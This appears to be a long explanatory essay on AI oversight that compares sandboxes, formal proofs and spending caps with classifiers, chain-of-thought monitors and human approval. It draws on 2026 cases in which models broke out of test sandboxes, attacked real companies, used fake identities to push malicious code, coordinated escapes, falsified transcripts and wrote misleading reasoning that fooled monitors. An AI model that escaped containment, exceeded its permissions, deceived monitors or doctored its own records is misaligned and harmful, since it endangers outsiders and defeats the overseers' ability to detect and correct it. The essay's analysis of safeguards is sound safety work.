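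The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. It did better on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, scoring 69%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

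The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. But *IdeaTaste* (2026) also found weaknesses in models' judgement using a different method, in which experts reviewed AI-written proposals and research papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A manager who judged such proposals by how professional they looked would miss much of what was wrong with them.

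### When people can state the goal completely

Mathematics is the opposite case. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed.

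The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this kind of checking as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Every proof must pass through a small component of Lean called the kernel, much as every file access must pass through a reference monitor. The kernel rejects any step that the rules of logic don't allow.

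The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, so nobody had to trust Claude. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends stronger checks for them. A checker can't make an AI try hard. A half-hearted attempt would have left Alpöge without a proof that Lean would accept, and could have wasted time, but it couldn't have made a false theorem pass as true.

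People still had to make sure that the statement was the right one, that the proof made no hidden assumptions, and that the checkers worked.

#### The statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that when n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy

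aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

A careless author might write this in Lean using its standard type for whole numbers, which includes zero. The statement would then be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

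Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the first version of the Riemann hypothesis statement in Lean did not exclude 1. Mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. Two colleagues noticed the problem, and the exclusion was added. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission would have made no difference.

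To trust the Riemann result, a person has to read only about twenty lines, although those lines use Mathlib definitions that other people have checked. Other statements are much harder to review. Xena reports that a recent Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked an important part of them. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

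A paper's written argument can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The check then supports the theorem stated in Lean but not the reasoning in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than problems that no computer program can solve. If so, no program can compare the prose with the Lean version in every case.

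#### The assumptions and the checkers

A proof is of little use if it assumes what it is supposed to show. Lean can list the axioms, or basic assumptions, used in the proof of any theorem. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein confirmed that this proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Proof checkers can have bugs, so they need checking too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), a week-old version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the flaw.

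Lean has since gained a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof assumes set theory is consistent, and that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Lean therefore also includes a version written in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

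The Riemann proof passed all these checkers and several others. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

People were certain of the result before they had a full explanation of it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from AI models. The version of 22 November was 265 pages long and still depended on 13 steps that it did not prove.

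The company can state a few of its goals with mathematical precision, such as keeping total payments equal to the total of the approved invoices. Developers can also prove some properties of software. For most other goals, a fixed rule has to leave the final decision to a person.

### When the rule ends in human approval

How well an approval rule works depends on how much attention people give to each request. Anthropic has published detailed figures on this from Claude Code, its coding agent, which was designed to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files.

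Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, so they evidently read the plans, though they may have rejected many because they wanted something different and not because the plans were dangerous.

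Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They thought they were taking part in a coding study and did not know which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
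|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a result that favoured its classifier. But the testers' performance fell within the experiment, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

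Many users also weaken the rule or switch it off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for some commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

#### Asking less often

A sandbox can make many permission requests unnecessary, because an action that can't affect anything outside the sandbox needs no approval. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, a session with 50 requests would have only eight, too few to cause the user much fatigue. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, and many tasks need network access, which weakens the isolation.

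Anthropic's other answer was to let the classifier replace most of the requests. In August 2026 this became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. The classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's reasoning or the contents of files and web pages it has read. The agent's reasoning therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly.

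In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 17% of the 52 actions in which Claude had really gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some work may not mean that it can permanently delete anything. Nobody can fully specify in advance what a person has agreed to, either.

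Some of the classifier's instructions are worded as fixed rules. For example, it should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. But the classifier has to recognise such a transfer to block it, so the rule fails if a harmful transfer looks harmless. A sandbox with no connection to that destination would prevent the transfer without having to recognise it. Anthropic notes that any probabilistic defence will miss something.

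Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment suggests that these reviews work better when there are few of them. In the earlier example, the second-key rule produced 20,000 approvals for every million payments. To reduce that number, the company could ask its key-holder to investigate only the largest new payees, and set a fixed cap on the total the agent can send to all the others.

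## Do the barriers hold against a system that can find their flaws?

A cap on what the invoice agent can send to new payees consists of code in a payment gateway and a number in a settings file. If the code has a bug, or someone types an extra zero, the company has no effective cap. A capable agent might discover this before the company does, and the company may not find out until the money has gone.

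In 2026 Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenAI each had a failure of this general kind, though all three know far more about security than an ordinary company does. They were running cybersecurity tests, in which an agent typically has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, they had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from doing dangerous cyber work. Safety therefore depended mostly on keeping the agents' attacks inside the tests.

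### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, and neither company knew the machines were connected. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden data. Four models attacked real systems.

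| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
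| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into the systems of an unrelated company | Eventually decided that the target was real and stopped |

The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. After OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents in July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in records the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found no other case as serious.

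The three incidents found in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact. A reviewer who checked a random tenth of the runs would have had less than an even chance of seeing any of the six:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

A closed connection would have stopped all six without anyone reading a transcript. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

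### Reasoning that misled its readers

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

By then Anthropic's researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, given the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

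The same text also misled Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors. When Anthropic ran them over the three incidents it had studied in depth, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted its claim that nothing was real. Mythos 5 wrote plenty of reasoning, but its justification was wrong, which is a different problem from the common worry that models will write too little. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

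Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

### UK AISI's decision to allow internet access

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

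The agents did not break out of the sandbox that separated them from UK AISI's other systems, or try to. The sandbox protected UK AISI, as intended, but it did not protect outsiders, just as the second-key rule does not stop an inflated invoice from an existing supplier.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but UK AISI didn't discover it until 28 July, when its general network security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the discovery. UK AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as abilities grew.

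A faulty prompt made the task look impossible in some runs, which may have pushed agents towards drastic solutions. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

In another test, a barrier stopped an agent and helped to expose it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that was given a task that was impossible by mistake and tried to reach the test infrastructure from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but UK AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

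### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI's case is harder for defenders of barriers, because its agents broke through one. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI ran an internal service to supply the software packages they needed. According to OpenAI, agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and got out through it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories, looking for material that would help them pass their tests.

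An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

OpenAI had several warnings:

- **May.** Agents used the package service to leave each other messages, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this.
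- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July.** After the service crashed, investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents began to exploit a different flaw.

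Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before it knew OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the breach the next day.

Software detected some of the signs of misbehaviour, but they were hard to interpret because an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker. The evidence on restricting actions is just as worrying. OpenAI fixed one way out in early July, and within days its agents were using another. Anderson's requirement that the enforcing part be small enough to check completely would have ruled out relying on a full commercial package service.

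It also helped the agents that there were many of them, since a flaw that few runs would find is likely to be found by at least one run in a large number. Agents shared credentials and findings on their message board, so one agent's success could help the rest.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They too describe a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on the message board. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so their work is less of a check on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings.

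A day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, it described a separate case. It had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

### Repairs of both kinds

UK AISI promised three changes before it would resume its riskiest tests. First, staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and finer network controls would limit what agents could do with it. Second, a monitor would watch each test live and could block actions. Third, test designers would assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and check that each task had a legitimate solution. UK AISI had made all three changes by 1 October, with support from the NCSC. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*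 (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

OpenAI's plan also covered both kinds of safeguard, with tighter network and access controls, more confined execution, regular automated security testing, and chain-of-thought monitoring. By October, according to OpenAI's account of its detection system, the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR reported that month that it had found gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covered in July.

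Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model look for holes in it under close supervision.

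One of its new rules is that prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement about access is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is part of the exercise.

All three organisations used both detection and restriction. That seems right, since in each case a gap in the barrier did more damage because nobody responded in time. At OpenAI, missing the alarms would have done no harm if the sandbox had been sealed, and responding to them promptly would have contained the escape.

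However, a flaw in one layer must not disable the others. One of OpenAI's lessons is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent of one another. If the invoice agent's monitor reads its logs from a server that the agent can take over, a single flaw disables both the barrier and the monitor. For the barrier itself, the standard set by UK AISI (2026) is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

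### Being able to break out and trying to

A model that could defeat a sandbox may never try, and a reckless model may try constantly and fail. The chance of a breakout is the product of the two:

P(breakout) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Anthropic has measured something close to the first factor. Its researchers gave models a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

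Newer models also did better in Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

UK AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it attempted to cheat in the institute's cyber tests. Every model sometimes tried, and the institute thinks the details of training matter a great deal. Developers may therefore be able to make models less inclined to break out even as their abilities grow.

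XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm in the replication only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

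A model that attempts breakouts less often can still break out as often as before if more of its attempts succeed. The attempt rate fell about thirteenfold, from 39% to 3.1%, and a rise in the success rate per attempt from 5% to 63% would cancel that fall. Those two success rates are invented, but when UK AISI told models to escape past an action-only monitor, Mythos 5.2 succeeded unnoticed far more often than earlier models had. Repetition also makes an attempt more likely. At 3.1% per scenario, 100 independent scenarios of this kind would have a 96% chance of producing at least one attempt. These scenarios were unusually tempting, so ordinary work should produce fewer attempts, but large developers run agents many thousands of times.

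### A network that fell every time

AI models are getting better at cyberattacks very quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built a series of harder networks and spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A security firm helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

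| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models worked without human help, tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier networks. It believes the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

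The test favoured the attacker in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A team with good alarms would have had about 15 hours to notice the model's typical attack, which is a reason to combine barriers with monitoring. However, OpenAI's staff had several days in July to stop their agents and did not.

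A company network is also a very large barrier, with many programs, accounts and settings, any of which may contain a mistake. A sandbox with no outside connection can be quite small. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence against relying on ordinary good practice to contain a model like Astra, but much weaker evidence against a barrier simple enough to check completely.

### Proofs for the barrier itself

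The same abilities can help defenders. Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, and a developer can do this before an agent can exploit them. But failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure, which was Anderson's complaint about break-in tests.

A mathematical proof can go further, and AI has made such proofs much less work to write. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Experts had previously spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

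One of the new proofs is about a library for RISC-V computer chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library (programs that do one thing at a time) cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is far stronger than testing because it covers every such input, including any that a very capable attacker might invent. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or flaws other than memory errors.

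Proofs of this kind would have made little difference to most of the failures of 2026. Anthropic's open connection was a configuration error, and UK AISI had granted internet access deliberately. OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws, but at least one of those flaws was a mistake in how the package service granted permissions, which a proof about memory errors would not rule out. To rule it out, someone would have had to state the right permission rule and prove that the service obeyed it.

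The company could try this with its payment gateway, which is a much smaller program than a package service. An AI model might prove that the gateway never sends new payees more than the cap in total, whatever the agent asks it to do. Someone would still have to enter the right cap and close every other route to the bank.

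## How much weight can either kind of oversight bear?

A company can run a fraud monitor alongside a payment gateway that provably enforces its cap, and it then has to decide how much it can trust the agent to do. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. UK AISI reports that the experts disagreed on how far developers can rely on safeguards around a running model, and how far they need stronger evidence before it runs that the model itself is aligned.

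Some people think that layers of both kinds of oversight are enough for now. Others would rely mainly on restrictions that still work if nobody can read the model's reasoning. A more pessimistic group expects both kinds to fail against much more capable models, so that safety would have to depend on the model's own alignment or development would have to slow down.

### Layers of both kinds

In May 2026 UK AISI judged that oversight techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time. Taylor, speaking personally, called the state of oversight "Not great, not terrible", because people can usually catch AIs that deliberately misbehave. Both judgements predate GPT-6 Astra. *Loss of Oversight* recommends combining chain-of-thought monitors, action-only monitors, control protocols, tests and probes, so that each covers gaps in the others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls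 this defence in depth and reports that developers are adopting it.

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

| Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses | Share of all cases that both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
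| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (the same cases defeat both) | 10% |

In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests in Claude Code, human testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. People were therefore more likely to miss a dangerous command if the classifier had missed it too.

A monitor can also stop an agent from trying again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through a barrier, 22 independent attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one success. Now add a monitor that independently catches 90% of attempts in time to block them, and suppose the company shuts the agent down after the first catch. Each attempt then has a 90% chance of ending the agent's run, a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of leaving the agent free to try again. The chance that it ever succeeds is

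0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

however persistent it is. This assumes that someone acts on the first alarm.

Supporters of layering can argue that the failures of 2026 happened because layers were missing. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor was not running at the time. The claim is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI, which built the monitor after learning what to look for.

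### Safeguards that fail together

Two monitors that read the same reasoning are likely to miss the same cases. If the invoice agent never mentions that a supplier is fake, neither monitor can read about it, and a plausible excuse may mislead both. Using the same underlying model for both makes shared misses more likely.

Monitoring and later investigation can also fail together, because both rely on the same records. Henry cites METR's finding that agents in the Hugging Face incident had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. All these changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed more convincing ones.

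A monitor and a network block have less in common, so a flaw in one does not by itself weaken the other. But a single mistake can weaken both. At Anthropic, test machines were online but described as offline in the prompts, which removed the barrier and gave Mythos 5 the excuse that later misled the monitors.

Rising capability is a more general cause of failure in both safeguards. A model that gets better at finding software flaws may also get better at controlling what it writes. If each safeguard's miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, the chance that both miss rises from 1% to 9%, even if the failures remain independent. A capable agent also doesn't choose its attempts at random. If one action in a thousand would get past both safeguards, an agent that can work out which one is much more likely to succeed than an agent that picks at random.

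Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training and use them as an independent check. A held-out probe can serve as that check only if it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the monitor used in training.

### Limits that work on an unreadable model

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued for relying on controls outside the model. According to 蕃新聞's *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀* (2026), a commentary on a Taiwanese news site, he called readable reasoning an important basis for governance but not enough by itself. He said the most trustworthy system is one that can run safely even when people can't fully trust its model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes much the same view.

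The best argument for this view is that a limit can set a maximum loss. If the gateway caps payments to new payees at £20,000 a month, and no other route to the bank exists, the company can't lose more than £20,000 a month to fake new suppliers. This is true whether the agent reasons in English or entirely in activations. A monitor with 95% recall doesn't set a maximum, because a payment it misses could be the largest.

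However, the cap covers only one kind of harm, and no similar limit exists for bad advice or poor safety research. Monitoring actions as well as limiting them helps, but Taylor considers monitoring actions alone insufficient. Limits can therefore provide most of the oversight in narrow jobs, such as paying approved invoices. As the company gives the agent broader work, it has to grant more permissions, so the limits rule out less.

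### Relying on alignment, or slowing down

In its system card for Astra, OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour. A model like Astra has to pass alignment tests before the company uses it internally. Although it relies mainly on alignment, OpenAI also uses significant computing power to monitor all external use of Astra in which the model can operate tools.

The argument for this position is that a safeguard matters only when a model tries to get past it. In the earlier arithmetic, rising capability increased the joint miss rate ninefold, and better alignment could cancel that increase by making attempts one-ninth as frequent. Better alignment can also prevent harms that no external safeguard handles well, such as deliberately poor research.

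Developers judge whether a model is aligned partly from monitors and tests. A model that hides its aims could make alignment results look good and also evade the monitor, so alignment and monitoring are not independent safeguards. The experts in *Loss of Oversight* disagreed on whether honeypots, controlled scenarios meant to bring out misbehaviour, provide meaningful evidence. OpenAI noted in Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

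Some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that current methods will be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One researcher argued that models smarter than people could trick them, which would defeat many existing safeguards.

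Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" for monitors. The sources are mostly anonymous and the article gives no rates, so the article is weak evidence on how often this happens. But the sources know about models that few outsiders can test, so their concerns deserve weight.

One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would stop customers from misusing them, but would not stop a misaligned model from attacking its developer or escaping during a test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September,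 and that its leaders said this came "at a real competitive cost".

### Comparing the costs

The value of a restriction depends on how much harm the monitor misses. In the earlier example, 100 of a million payments are harmful. If each harmful payment loses £8,000 and reviewers cost £40 an hour, the monitor with 95% recall prevents £760,000 in losses, and checking its alarms takes about 840 hours, which costs about £34,000.

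The second-key rule requires 20,000 approvals. At five minutes each, these take 1,667 hours and cost about £67,000. If half of the harmful payments go to new payees and the key-holder never makes a mistake, the rule saves another £20,000, so it costs more than it saves.

If the agent becomes harder to monitor and recall falls to 50%, the same rule saves £200,000. The rule pays for itself once recall falls below about 83%. A company that rejected the rule as too expensive should therefore repeat the calculation whenever it changes the agent's model. These invented figures leave out the cost of delaying legitimate payments. If one bad payment could bankrupt the company, the average loss is the wrong measure, and the rule may be worth having even with excellent monitoring.

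The company could save money by approving payments faster. At twenty seconds each, 20,000 approvals would take only 111 hours. But approvals that fast would only look like a check. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, without examining how the system had classified its targets.

Reviewers may also get worse at reviewing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as an AI system does more of the intellectual work, its reviewers have less direct command of that work and become less able to notice errors. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) adds that people can intervene effectively only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small problems become serious. Having the key-holder process some invoices without the agent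 might preserve some of that knowledge, but it would slow the work.

Monitoring costs money even when it raises no alarms. Constantin reports that OpenAI has accepted a 20% compute overhead for monitoring its own systems. Restrictions reduce the useful work an agent can do, especially when its job requires web access.

### What each kind adds to a safety case

A safety case for the invoice agent might claim that the agent can't cost the company more than £50,000 in a month before someone stops it. The company then has to support that claim with evidence.

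miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, describes two common arguments. An *inability argument* says that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. This becomes harder to defend as models improve. A *control argument* accepts that the model might be capable of the harm and says that the safeguards will prevent it. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 relied heavily on control arguments. It considered nine pathways to catastrophic harm and argued that monitoring and other safeguards gave meaningful but incomplete assurance against each.

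A restriction can support a control argument with claims that people can inspect or even prove. For the invoice agent, the company would have to show that every payment passes through the gateway, that the gateway enforces the cap and that the agent can't change the settings. It would also have to show that the payments the gateway allows can't cause more than £50,000 in total losses. If they can, the safety case needs a monitor.

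Evidence for a monitor is mostly statistical. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about the companies' monitors, including that they cover every internal use of the models, would detect a rogue deployment inside the company, and are themselves trustworthy. High recall on a test set supports only the claim about detection, and it is not evidence about an agent that nobody is monitoring.

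The two kinds of evidence also go out of date differently. A proof about the gateway remains valid while the code and its assumptions stay the same, even if the company installs a more capable agent, but a recall figure measured on the old agent may be wrong for the new one from the start. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which properties their safety arguments depend on and forecast whether those properties will last, so the arguments do not "silently expire".

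Many organisations don't make the argument. *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI* objects that policy frameworks, company safety reports and technical standards widely assume that meaningful oversight is possible and either likely or already happening. A safety case is useful partly because it forces a developer to defend that assumption.

### Rules to keep reasoning readable

If readable reasoning matters so much, governments or developers could require it. This requirement would be a procedural invariant for developers, since it would apply to every model, whether or not anyone suspected it of misbehaving.

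O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* is milder, asking developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when they decide whether to train or deploy a model.

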